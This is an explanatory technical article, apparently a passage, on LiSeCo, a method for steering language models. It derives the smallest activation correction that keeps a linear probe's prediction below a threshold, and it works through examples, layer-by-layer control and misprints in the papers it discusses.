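# Smallest activation corrections that keep a linear probe's prediction in a safe half-space

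## Activations, linear probes and steering

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes a long series of intermediate vectors, which researchers can measure and alter during generation. Activation steering means altering these vectors on purpose, for instance to make the text less toxic or to switch it from English to Spanish. The common method adds the same vector every time. A more sparing method checks the current vector with a small classifier and, only if the classifier's prediction is unacceptable, moves the vector by the shortest step that makes the prediction acceptable. The best-known version of this method is Linear Semantic Control, or *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024, revised 2026).

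### From tokens to probabilities

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers, a step known as embedding. In Llama-3-8B, one of the three models in the LiSeCo experiments, $d$ is 4,096. The vector then passes through the model's layers, of which Llama-3-8B has 32. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what came in:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_{t+1}(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation, the model's vector for one token after layer $t$. The subscript counts layers, not token positions. The update $u_{t+1}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from the activations of earlier tokens (the formula omits this dependence), and from a small feed-forward network, which works on the token's own vector.

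Engineers call the running sum the residual stream. Layers add to it without overwriting it, so a vector added after layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it. The vector also changes the input to those layers, and therefore the updates they compute.

After the last layer, $T$, a step called unembedding turns the final activation into a prediction. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector of weights, and the weighted sum of the activation's entries gives that token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token from this distribution and appends it to the text. Generating the next token requires another pass through all the layers.

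Cheng and Amo Alonso sort existing methods by where they intervene in this pipeline. A user can change the prompt, though success tends to depend on the exact wording. Fine-tuning changes the layers for every later use of the model. Decoding methods leave the layers unchanged and use an outside evaluator to edit the final probabilities, which can slow generation. Activation methods keep the weights fixed and change the vectors that pass between layers, so the change can differ from one token to the next and the user can switch it off.

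### Probes and half-spaces

A linear probe is a classifier, trained separately from the model, that predicts an attribute of the text from a single activation. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The outcome is the raw score, $w_t \cdot x_t$, where $w_t$ holds the probe weights for layer $t$. The sigmoid function then squeezes the raw score into a probability:

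$$\sigma(w_t \cdot x_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_t \cdot x_t}}$$

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and larger scores give higher probabilities. If the attribute is toxicity, $w_t$ points in the direction in which predicted toxicity rises fastest.

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained one such probe for each layer. For toxicity, they ran 30,000 online comments through the language model and kept the activation of each comment's last token, the only one whose attention covers the entire comment. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the comments to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the labels, and tested the probes on the remaining fifth. Training took about two minutes per layer on one graphics processor. In the middle layers, the probes classified about 90% of the test comments correctly. Probes for negative sentiment reached a little over 80%, and probes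 that separate English from Spanish came close to 100%.

Linear probes can work even though a weighted sum cannot make one entry matter only when another is large, and the model's layers are highly nonlinear. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which Cheng and Amo Alonso take from earlier work by Park and colleagues. It holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so the degree to which a concept is present corresponds to how far the activation extends along the concept's direction.

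People use the name for two different claims. The first is that a weighted sum of the activation's entries suffices to detect the concept. The second is that pushing the activation along the direction changes the output in the matching way. Probe accuracy is evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second, because a probe may detect something that merely accompanies toxicity in the training texts and that the later layers never use.

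To turn a probe into a rule, the user picks a threshold $p$, the highest predicted probability of the unwanted attribute that is still acceptable. The sigmoid always rises with the raw score, so a limit on the probability is the same thing as a limit on the raw score. The activations that meet the limit,

$$\{x : \sigma(w_t \cdot x) \le p\},$$

form the safe half-space. The activations with a predicted probability of exactly $p$ form the boundary, a flat surface at right angles to $w_t$. In two dimensions it is a straight line, in three a plane, and in 4,096 a surface of 4,095 dimensions that still has just two sides.

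If an activation has only two entries and the probe weights are $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(2, 1)$ has a raw score of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ and a predicted probability of 0.88. This puts it on the unsafe side of a 0.5 threshold, which corresponds to a raw score of 0. The activation $(-3, 1)$ has a raw score of $-1$ and a probability of 0.27, so it is safe. The activation $(-2, 4)$ is far from $(2, 1)$ but has the same raw score of 2, because the two differ only in a direction parallel to the boundary. Moving an activation in such a direction never changes its score, and a real model has thousands of these directions.

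### Steering with a fixed vector

Most activation steering needs no probe. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, in a method they call Contrastive Activation Addition, start from pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, such as a factual and a hallucinated answer. They subtract the activations within each pair and average over the pairs. The result is a difference in means: the average activation with the attribute minus the average activation without it. During generation they add this steering vector $v_t$ at every token after the user's prompt, multiplied by a coefficient $c$ of their choice:

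$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + c\,v_t$$

A positive $c$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative $c$ weakens it. Activation Addition takes even less work, because it gets its vector from a single pair of prompts. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's example, one subtracts the activations for "hate" from those for "love" and adds the difference at each layer. This requires no labelled data or training, which is an advantage over methods built on probes.

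Both recipes have two faults. First, they add the vector even when the text is harmless. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a paper in Apple's list of machine-learning research, reports that uniform steering degrades a model's performance on inputs that did not need it. Second, neither recipe determines $c$, so practitioners try a range of strengths and keep the one whose output they like best. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* describes these sweeps as the standard procedure and adds that they use uncalibrated units, so a coefficient of 4 has no meaning outside the particular model and layer.

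The alternative is to check the activation first and move it only as far as the boundary. At each controlled layer, meaning each layer the user chooses to check, the probe computes its prediction for the current activation. If the prediction is above the threshold, the method adds the smallest correction, which is the shortest vector that takes the activation to the boundary. Otherwise, the activation passes on unchanged. The correction has a closed-form solution, so finding it requires no search or trial run through the network.

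In the two-entry example, suppose the fixed steering vector has length 3 and points directly away from predicted toxicity, and the threshold is still 0.5. Since $w$ has length 1, adding this vector lowers every raw score by 3.

| Activation | Raw score | After the fixed vector | After the smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |

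The fixed vector pushes the first activation further than necessary, moves the second although it was already safe, and leaves the third on the unsafe side, and no single coefficient would correct all three errors.

LiSeCo still requires some trial and error, because someone has to choose the threshold. When Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with other methods, they showed each method at its best setting, which for LiSeCo was a maximum predicted probability of 0.005. Few people would have guessed such a strict threshold in advance. But because the threshold is a probability, its intended meaning is clear, and the same value applies at every layer.

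Some competing methods do more than add a fixed vector. Cheng and Amo Alonso count Linear AcT among the methods that push by a constant amount, which seems a little unfair. AcT learns a map from the distribution of toxic activations to that of non-toxic ones, and such a map can shift different activations by different amounts. However, AcT doesn't require the shifted activation to land on the safe side of a boundary.

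### Layers as time steps

Checking and then correcting is an old idea in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with systems that change over time and can be influenced as they do. In a heated room, for example, the *state*, or quantity of interest, is the temperature, and the *input*, or what the controller adds, is heat from the radiator. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold throughout, such as a temperature of at least 18 degrees. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states over the night. The controller is usually also designed to keep a *cost* low, such as the fuel burned, while respecting the constraint.

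A language model has no such clock, but its layers come in a fixed order, and each one turns the previous activation into the next. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore treat the layers as time steps:

$$x_0 = E(s), \qquad \tilde{x}_t = x_t + \theta_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = \ell_{t+1}(\tilde{x}_t), \qquad y = U(x_T)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $E$ is the embedding, $\ell_{t+1}$ is the whole operation of layer $t+1$ (its input plus its update), and $U$ is the unembedding. The state is the activation $x_t$. The control input $\theta_t$ is the vector that the controller adds after layer $t$, which is zero at layers outside the controlled set. The trajectory is the sequence of activations from the first layer to the last. It covers the production of one token, and the next token starts a new trajectory from the longer text.

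The controller picks the smallest input that keeps the corrected activation in the safe half-space at every controlled layer. It minimises size because the unmodified model already writes fluent text, and a small change to its activations should leave most of that fluency intact. Size is therefore a proxy for text quality. Plug and Play, a steering method from 2019, put the desired attribute in the objective, where it is traded off against other goals and may not be achieved. Here safety is a constraint, so the controller cannot give it up for a smaller input.

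Cheng and Amo Alonso use this point to distinguish steering from control, two terms the literature often conflates. In their usage, steering biases the model towards an outcome without guaranteeing it, whereas control enforces a stated condition with a formal guarantee. By that definition, LiSeCo controls activations. They treat its effect on the finished text as a hypothesis to test.

Control engineers make a related distinction between open-loop inputs, which are fixed in advance, and feedback, where the input depends on a measurement of the current state. A radiator on a timer is open-loop, and one with a thermostat uses feedback. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises existing steering methods as open-loop. That description fits a constant steering vector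 but not the smallest correction, whose length depends on the raw score of the activation the layer has just produced.

### The versions of LiSeCo

The method first appeared in a May 2024 preprint. Later that year, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso presented it as a poster, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, at the NeurIPS 2024 workshop Foundation Model Interventions. In that version, they tested the method on toxicity and negative sentiment and claimed a guarantee "in-probability". The 2026 revision, retitled *LiSeCo: Linear Semantic Control for Language Generation*, has two authors and credits Baroni with early feedback. It adds switching from English to Spanish as a third task and words the guarantee differently.

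The revised paper's venue is less certain. Cheng's *CV 2026* lists the work, still under its old title, as submitted to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which reviews papers openly on the website OpenReview. The retitled paper links to its reviews there, which suggests that the journal accepted it, but the link does not confirm this or give a month of publication.

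## From a probe's threshold to the smallest correction

Every correction in LiSeCo points along the probe weights, and those weights also determine its length. Any fault in a probe therefore carries over into the correction, so it makes sense to start with how the probes are trained.

### Training the probes

Cheng and colleagues took the comments for their toxicity probes from a Kaggle competition. Human annotators had labeled each comment toxic or non-toxic, and half are toxic. For negative sentiment, the 2026 revision uses film reviews, tweets and customer reviews. Customer reviews with one or two stars count as negative, those with four or five count as not negative, and three-star reviews are excluded. The language texts come from FLORES+, a collection of sentences translated into many languages.

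The revision also describes the labels more generally, as ratings from an external scorer, a separate classifier that reads a text and rates its attribute. The probe must reproduce this rating from a single activation. In training, the scorer rates text the language model has just read. During generation, the user cares about the text still to come, so LiSeCo relies on one activation carrying information about both.

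Each layer's probe trains separately on the stored last-token activations, so the subscript $t$ can go. The probe turns a stored activation $x$ into a predicted probability $q = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, and the cross-entropy loss compares $q$ with the label $y$, which is 1 for a text with the unwanted attribute and 0 for a text without it:

$$-\bigl[\,y \ln q + (1-y)\ln(1-q)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose the probe gives a comment a toxicity probability of 0.982. The loss is $-\ln 0.982$, or about 0.02, if the comment is toxic, and $-\ln 0.018$, or about 4, if it is harmless. Because confident mistakes add far more to the loss than confident correct answers do, training mostly works on removing them.

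The Adam optimiser lowers the average loss by changing the weights in small steps over 1,000 passes through the training data. In plain gradient descent, each text would shift $w$ by an amount proportional to $(y - q)\,x$, so a toxic comment with too low a prediction would move $w$ towards its activation, and a harmless comment with too high a prediction would move $w$ away from its activation. Adam uses the same gradients but rescales the step for each entry of $w$.

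The toxicity probes were trained on about 24,000 comments, and the language probes on only about 1,600 examples. Training sets this small seem to do little harm to accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues retrained the toxicity probes for Llama-3-8B on 250 comments, accuracy on the same 6,000 test comments did not fall severely.

In the 2024 experiments, the toxicity probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 to 15. It was above 65% at every layer, and averaged over all layers it was 89.6% for Pythia-6.9B, 87.2% for Llama-3-8B and 86.0% for Mistral-7B. Guessing would give 50%, because the two classes are the same size.

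A middle-layer probe with 90% accuracy for toxicity misclassifies about 600 of the 6,000 test comments. LiSeCo makes no correction when a probe misses toxic text, and makes an unnecessary one when a probe flags harmless text. These accuracies are for a threshold of 0.5, but LiSeCo's best results came at a threshold of 0.005. The lower threshold moves the boundary so that the probes flag more texts, including harmless ones.

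### From a probability to a raw score

The user states the limit as a probability, but the geometry is easier in raw scores. Write $z = w \cdot x$ for the raw score. The requirement that the predicted probability be at most $p$ then becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \le p \iff 1 + e^{-z} \ge \frac{1}{p} \iff e^{-z} \ge \frac{1-p}{p} \iff z \le \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first step inverts both sides, which reverses the inequality because both are positive. The last step takes logarithms and changes the sign, which reverses the inequality again. We call the limit on the right $c$. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so $c = \ln(1/9) = -2.20$.

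No approximation has entered, so the boundary is exactly flat.

Tiny thresholds are also less extreme than they look once converted to raw scores. For small $p$, the limit $c$ on the raw score is very close to $\ln p$, so each division of $p$ by ten lowers $c$ by about 2.3. A threshold of 0.01 gives a limit of $-4.6$, and a threshold of one in a hundred million gives $-18.4$, which is about four times as far from zero. A threshold of exactly 0 would require an infinitely low score, which no finite correction could reach.

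### The shortest step to the boundary

The problem at one layer is now to find the vector $\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot(x+\theta) \le c,$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$, the squared length, is the sum of the squared entries of $\theta$. The shortest vector and the vector with the smallest squared length are the same, and squaring gets rid of a root. Length here means ordinary Euclidean distance, which is a choice, and other measures of size lead to other corrections.

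If the activation is already safe, $\theta = 0$ satisfies the condition, and no vector is shorter than that.

If the activation is unsafe, split the step into a part along $w$ and a part $v$ at right angles to it, so that $\theta = a\,w + v$ with $w \cdot v = 0$. The new raw score and the squared length are

$$w\cdot(x+\theta) = w\cdot x + a\|w\|^2, \qquad \|\theta\|^2 = a^2\|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2.$$

The part $v$ is at right angles to the weights, so it adds to the step's length without changing the score, as eCampusOntario's *Euclidean projection on a set* explains. The best step therefore has $v = 0$, which leaves only the number $a$ to choose.

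The constraint requires $a \le (c - w\cdot x)/\|w\|^2$. The right-hand side is negative, because the activation is unsafe and $w \cdot x$ exceeds $c$. Among the permitted values, the one closest to zero gives the shortest step, and that is the limit itself. The smallest correction is therefore

$$\theta^* = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\; w & \text{if } \sigma(w\cdot x) > p, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

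For an unsafe activation, the smallest correction has length $(w\cdot x - c)/\|w\|$, which is the raw score's excess over $c$ divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. This correction is unique because the argument above rules out every other vector.

Mathematicians call this operation the projection of a point onto a half-space, and it long predates language models. Skaf's (2005) example code for Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* computes it for random points in ten dimensions, using the same formula and the same two cases.

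Cheng and colleagues reach the formula by another route, with Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets a price on violating the constraint, which makes it possible to write the objective and the constraint as one function:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = \|\theta\|^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(w\cdot(x+\theta) - c\bigr)$$

At the solution, four conditions hold, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

- The gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, so $2\theta + \lambda w = 0$.
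- The corrected activation is safe, so $w\cdot(x+\theta) \le c$.
- The price is not negative, so $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Either the price is zero or the corrected activation is exactly on the boundary.

If $\lambda = 0$, the gradient condition gives $\theta = 0$, which is acceptable only if the activation was safe to begin with. If $\lambda > 0$, the gradient condition gives $\theta = -\lambda w/2$, and the activation must end on the boundary. Putting this $\theta$ into $w\cdot(x+\theta) = c$ yields

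$$\lambda = \frac{2\,(w\cdot x - c)}{\|w\|^2},$$

and putting $\lambda$ back into $\theta = -\lambda w/2$ gives the formula above. The price comes out positive exactly when the activation is unsafe, as it should.

The condition $\lambda \ge 0$ separates LiSeCo's rule from a rule that fixes the score. MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, states that the corresponding multiplier can have either sign for a hyperplane but cannot be negative for a half-space. Requiring $w\cdot(x+\theta) = c$ would also move safe activations to the boundary and make them worse, whereas the inequality only allows corrections in the safe direction.

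The published proof has a small gap. Cheng and colleagues apply the conditions directly to the sigmoid constraint, and the sigmoid is neither convex nor concave. With such a constraint, every solution must satisfy the conditions, but satisfying them doesn't prove that a point is the minimum. Converting the threshold to a raw score first closes the gap because it makes the constraint linear, and with a convex objective and a linear constraint, any point that satisfies the conditions is the minimum.

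Written out in full, the corrected activation is

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w + \frac{c}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

The middle term removes the activation's component along $w$, and the last term replaces it with a fixed amount. All unsafe activations at a layer therefore end up with the same raw score, however unsafe they were. In Llama-3-8B, the activation's components in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to $w$ stay the same. The program can compute $c$ and $\|w\|^2$ in advance, so each check needs only one weighted sum, and each correction needs one more scaled addition.

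### A worked example

Take probe weights $w = (3, 4)$ and an activation $x = (1, 0.25)$. The squared length of $w$ is $9 + 16 = 25$, so its length is 5. The raw score is $3 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.25 = 4$, and the predicted probability is $1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.982$.

For a threshold of 0.1, the permitted raw score is $-2.197$. The score has to fall by 6.197, and the formula gives

$$\theta^* = \frac{-2.197 - 4}{25}\,(3, 4) = -0.2479\,(3, 4) \approx (-0.744, -0.992),$$

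with a length of $6.197/5 = 1.24$. The corrected activation is about $(0.256, -0.742)$. Its raw score is $3 \times 0.256 - 4 \times 0.742$, which is $-2.20$ after rounding, and the sigmoid of that is 0.1. The activation has landed on the boundary.

Other steps reach the same boundary but are longer. Changing only the second entry requires a step of 1.55, and changing only the first requires 2.07. The smallest correction changes both entries, in the proportion 3 to 4, because moving in that direction lowers the score the most per unit of distance.

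The multiplier in this example is $2 \times 6.197/25 = 0.496$, which is the rate at which the squared length of the smallest correction falls as the permitted score rises. If the user raised the permitted score by 0.1, from $-2.197$ to $-2.097$, the squared length would fall by about 0.05, from 1.54 to 1.49.

Stricter thresholds lengthen the step but leave its direction alone:

| Threshold $p$ | Permitted raw score | Smallest correction | Length |
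|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (−0.480, −0.640) | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | (−0.744, −0.992) | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | (−1.031, −1.375) | 1.72 |
| 0.005 | −5.29 | (−1.115, −1.487) | 1.86 |
| 0.00000001 | −18.42 | (−2.690, −3.587) | 4.48 |

With a stricter threshold, LiSeCo also corrects more activations. The activation $(-1, 0)$ has a raw score of $-3$ and a predicted probability of 0.047. It is safe at a threshold of 0.1, so LiSeCo leaves it unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.01 it needs a step of length 0.32.

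### Why the length of the probe weights matters

At a threshold of one half, the probe's accuracy depends only on the direction of $w$. Doubling the weights to $(6, 8)$ doubles every raw score without changing its sign, so the probe classifies every text as before. But the corrections for lower thresholds get shorter. The activation $(1, 0.25)$ now has a raw score of 8, and the step for a threshold of 0.1 has length $(8 + 2.197)/10 = 1.02$ instead of 1.24. For a threshold of 0.01, the length drops from 1.72 to 1.26. As the weights grow further, the boundaries for these thresholds approach the one-half boundary, which stays 0.80 away from the activation.

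So two probes with the same accuracy can produce quite different corrections, and the more confident one makes smaller changes. For the language probes, the length of $w$ may depend mostly on when training stopped. In Llama-3-8B, the probe has 4,096 weights and only about 1,600 training activations, so some choice of $w$ almost certainly puts every training example on its correct side. From there, lengthening $w$ always lowers the cross-entropy loss, because it makes correct predictions more confident. Adam's default settings don't penalize long weights, so training would keep lengthening $w$ for as long as it ran.

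This could be part of why useful thresholds are so low. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, adapted LiSeCo to choose the output language and tried thresholds from 0.1 down to $10^{-8}$. The lowest worked best for most of their models. Interpreted as a probability, that threshold requires near-certainty about the language, but it may just produce a step of reasonable length when the probe has a long weight vector. A prediction of $10^{-8}$ is meaningful as a probability only if the probe is well calibrated, which the derivation does not require.

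### Probes with a bias term

Many linear classifiers add a constant $b$, called a bias, so that the raw score is $w\cdot x + b$. LiSeCo's probes have none. With a bias, the smallest correction for an unsafe activation becomes

$$\theta^* = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w\cdot x - b}{\|w\|^2}\; w.$$

Changing the bias shifts the boundary parallel to itself. This changes which activations need a correction and how long the correction is, but not its direction. With $b = -1$ in the worked example, the raw score is 3 instead of 4, and the length of the correction for a threshold of 0.1 falls from 1.24 to 1.04.

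Without a bias, the one-half boundary has to pass through the zero vector, although actual activations may all be far from zero. Michaelov and colleagues describe the activations of such models as highly anisotropic, meaning that they spread unevenly over the available directions. If the activations share a roughly constant component, training can imitate a bias by putting weight on that component, since this adds about the same amount to every score. But the correction runs along $w$, so it then also moves the activation along the shared component, which carries no information about toxicity. A probe with an explicit bias could give that component no weight, and the correction would leave it unchanged.

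The version with a bias has a history in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest change to an image that changes a network's label. For a linear classifier they give the step $-(w\cdot x + b)\,w/\|w\|^2$, which is LiSeCo's correction with a threshold of one half. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) contains the same step as a lemma. Both papers use the step to measure how much disturbance a classifier can withstand.

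An image network is not linear, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation at the current image, take the step, and repeat until the label changes. They then lengthen the total change by 2% to cross the boundary, because the procedure often stops on it. LiSeCo needs neither the repetition nor the extra length, because its probe is exactly linear in the activation and its constraint allows activations on the boundary. *ARGUS* (2025), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in a model's inputs, also computes its step in closed form from a probe's weights and bias, but aims for a point some way past the boundary.

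The changes that fooled image networks were tiny. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on photographs, the average change had about 0.2% of the length of the image vector. In one example, a picture of a whale is labeled "turtle" after the change but still looks like the same whale. LiSeCo uses the same arithmetic, but its correction is meant to change the property that the classifier detects, and the formula guarantees only a change in the classifier's output.

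### Keeping a prediction within a range

The 2026 revision also allows a lower limit, so that the user can ask for a probability between $\alpha^{\min}$ and $\alpha^{\max}$. The conversion to raw scores works separately for each limit:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha^{\min}}{1-\alpha^{\min}} \;\le\; w\cdot x \;\le\; \ln\frac{\alpha^{\max}}{1-\alpha^{\max}}$$

Call the two ends $c^{\min}$ and $c^{\max}$. The permitted activations no longer fill a half-space. They form a slab, the region between two parallel flat surfaces, with a thickness of $(c^{\max} - c^{\min})/\|w\|$. An activation can violate only one limit at a time, so the correction is the step to the nearer surface:

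$$\theta^* = \begin{cases} (c^{\max} - w\cdot x)\,w/\|w\|^2 & \text{if } w\cdot x > c^{\max}, \\ (c^{\min} - w\cdot x)\,w/\|w\|^2 & \text{if } w\cdot x < c^{\min}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and a permitted range from 0.1 to 0.9, the slab covers raw scores from $-2.197$ to $2.197$ and is 0.88 thick. The activation $(1, 0.25)$ has a score of 4 and moves by $(-0.216, -0.288)$, a distance of 0.36. The activation $(-1, -0.5)$ has a score of $-5$ and moves by $(0.336, 0.448)$, a distance of 0.56.

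Michaelov and colleagues use the range to steer in both directions with one probe. If the probe predicts the probability that a text is in English rather than Spanish, the only alternative, a range from 0 to 0.1 pushes the model towards Spanish and a range from 0.9 to 1 pushes it towards English. In each case one limit has no effect, because no prediction can go below 0 or above 1, so the slab becomes a half-space again.

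This works because there are two languages. Michaelov and colleagues first define a more general probe with a separate set of weights for each language, and then reduce the task to a source language and a target language. With three or more languages in the same probe, the condition "Spanish has a probability of at least 0.9" would read

$$\sum_{j \neq \text{Spanish}} e^{(w_j - w_{\text{Spanish}})\cdot x} \le \frac{1}{9}.$$

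If the sum has one term, taking the logarithm gives a limit on a weighted sum, so the boundary is flat. If the sum has several terms, the boundary is curved, and finding the nearest permitted point generally requires a numerical search.

### Fixing the length and minimising the score

The problem can also run the other way round. Instead of fixing the score and minimising the change, the user can fix the largest acceptable change, $r$, and ask for the lowest score that it can buy:

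$$\min_{\theta}\ w\cdot(x+\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta\| \le r$$

Cheng and colleagues call this the naturalness-first formulation, because the limit on the change protects the fluency of the text and the safety of the text has to make do with what is left. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\theta$ can never be lower than $-\|w\|\,r$, and it reaches this value only when $\theta$ has length $r$ and points directly against $w$. The answer is therefore

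$$\theta^* = -\,r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The step does not depend on the current activation $x$, so it is a fixed steering vector with a fixed coefficient, the kind of intervention that LiSeCo was meant to improve on. In the worked example with $r = 1$, the step is $(-0.6, -0.8)$. It lowers the score from 4 to $-1$ and the predicted probability from 0.982 to 0.27, which is still well above a threshold of 0.1. With $r = 1.24$, the step matches the smallest correction for that threshold. The two formulations give the same direction, and for any single unsafe activation there is a fixed length that gives the same step. But no single length does this for a whole text, because the distance to the boundary changes with every token.

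In the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues left the testing of this formulation to future work.

### Sign conventions and misprints

Anyone implementing these formulas from the papers needs to check which way $w$ points. In the 2024 version, each probe has two columns of weights, one per class, and applies a softmax to the two scores, which is equivalent to a sigmoid of the difference between them. Cheng and colleagues define $w$ as the non-toxic column minus the toxic one, so their $w$ points towards safety and the permitted limit appears as $\ln(1/p - 1)$. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ turns their formula into the one derived above.

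Michaelov and colleagues mix the two conventions in their table. They test whether $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ exceeds the upper limit, so $w$ points towards the attribute they want to limit, but the correction beside the test contains $\ln(1/\alpha - 1)$ where it should contain $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. With a limit of 0.1, the printed correction would move the activation in the worked example to a probability of 0.9. Their steering works in the experiments, so the error is probably only in the table.

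The 2026 revision replaces the sigmoid with a general function $\nu$, which may be any strictly monotonic function that turns a raw score into an attribute value. The correct formula then uses its inverse:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\nu^{-1}(\alpha) - w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\; w$$

The proof in the appendix derives $\nu^{-1}(\alpha)$ but prints $\nu(\alpha)$ in the result. If $\nu$ is the sigmoid, the printed version would bring every corrected activation to a probability of about 0.63 for an upper limit of 0.1 and 0.62 for a limit of 0.01, so the user's choice would hardly matter. The same paper's comparison with other steering methods uses the inverse correctly. The proof also has the wrong multiplier as positive when an activation is below the lower limit. The positive one should be the multiplier for the lower limit.

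The revision gives the solution to the fixed-length problem as $+\,r\,w/\|w\|$. This was correct in 2024, when $w$ pointed towards the safe class. If $w$ points towards toxicity, the plus sign maximises the score. In the worked example with $r = 1$, it would raise the predicted probability from 0.982 to 0.9999.

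## Correcting layer by layer instead of solving for the whole network

The formula for the smallest correction settles one layer. LiSeCo usually controls many, and a correction after one layer changes the input to every layer that follows. Cheng and colleagues therefore begin with a problem that covers all the controlled layers together:

$$\min_{\{\theta_t\}}\ \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\|\theta_t\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} w_t\cdot(x_t+\theta_t)\le c & \text{for every } t\in\mathcal{T},\\ x_{t+1}=\ell_{t+1}(x_t+\theta_t),\\ x_0=E(s). \end{cases}$$

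Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of controlled layers and $c$ is the threshold expressed as a raw score. The objective is the sum of the squared lengths of the corrections. The first constraint requires every corrected activation to lie in its layer's safe half-space, and the other two are the model's layer maps, starting from the embedded text $s$.

In Llama-3-8B, controlling 24 layers gives $24 \times 4{,}096 = 98{,}304$ unknowns, and each new token requires solving a new problem. Even an exact solution would cover only one token, although attention carries the corrected activations into the computation of later tokens.

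### Working backwards from the last layer

The standard tool for such problems is dynamic programming. Let $V_t(x)$ be the smallest total squared length that the corrections from layer $t$ onwards can have if the activation $x$ arrives at layer $t$. At the last layer only one correction remains, so $V_T(x)$ is the squared length of the smallest correction there. For an earlier controlled layer,

$$V_t(x) = \min_{\theta:\; w_t\cdot(x+\theta)\le c}\ \Bigl[\,\|\theta\|^2 + V_{t+1}\bigl(\ell_{t+1}(x+\theta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

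The method computes $V_T$ first, then $V_{T-1}$, and so on down to the first layer. It then chooses each correction by balancing that correction's length against the length of the later corrections it will require. The procedure relies on Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the earlier corrections were, the remaining ones must be optimal for the resulting activation.

For a language model, this works for only one step. $V_T$ has a closed formula, but $V_{T-1}$ does not, because it contains an entire transformer layer. Tabulating its values is also infeasible, since a grid with ten points for each of an activation's 4096 entries would contain $10^{4096}$ activations.

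The layers are also non-convex, so the set of activations that a layer maps into the safe half-space of layer $t+1$ can be curved or split into separate pieces. A search that improves the corrections in small steps may then stop at a local rather than a global optimum.

Such a search would also be slow. Each improvement requires a forward pass through the layers and a backward pass to compute gradients, and the search starts again at the next token, while ordinary generation needs one forward pass per token. Cheng and colleagues reject dynamic programming because of this delay and because it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

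### Solving each layer alone

LiSeCo avoids this difficulty by dropping the layer maps. At each controlled layer, it treats the incoming activation as fixed and solves the one-layer problem in closed form.

This method is better described as greedy than as a relaxation, the term Cheng and colleagues use. A relaxation usually means an easier problem whose minimum is no higher than the original's. LiSeCo's corrections satisfy every constraint of the original problem, because the real layers run in between, so their total size can't be below the original minimum. It may be larger than necessary, but the activations stay safe as measured by the probes.

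To produce one token, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Embed the text so far.
2. Run the next layer on the current activation, including any correction made after the previous layer.
3. If the layer is a controlled one, compute the probe's prediction.
4. If the prediction is above the upper limit, add the shortest step down to that limit. If it is below the lower limit, add the shortest step up to it. Otherwise add nothing.
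5. Return to step 2 until the last layer is done.
6. Unembed the final activation, draw a token and append it to the text.

Checking and correcting the activations adds little arithmetic. With 24 controlled layers, the checks take about 98,000 multiplications per token and the corrections take at most the same number again, compared with roughly 8 billion for Llama-3-8B itself.

### What planning ahead would save

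Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and the current activation is $(1, 1)$. At layer 1, the first entry must be at most 0. Layer 2 multiplies the second entry by 10, and the result must be at most 0.

Layer-by-layer correction first removes the 1 in the first entry, which takes a correction of squared size $1^2 = 1$. It leaves the second entry unchanged because layer 1 has no constraint on it. The next layer turns that entry into 10, and removing the 10 takes a correction of squared size $10^2 = 100$. The total is 101.

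A planner would reduce the second entry early, while it is still small. If the first correction lowers it by $b$, the amount left for layer 2 is $10(1-b)$, and the total cost is

$$1 + b^2 + 100\,(1-b)^2.$$

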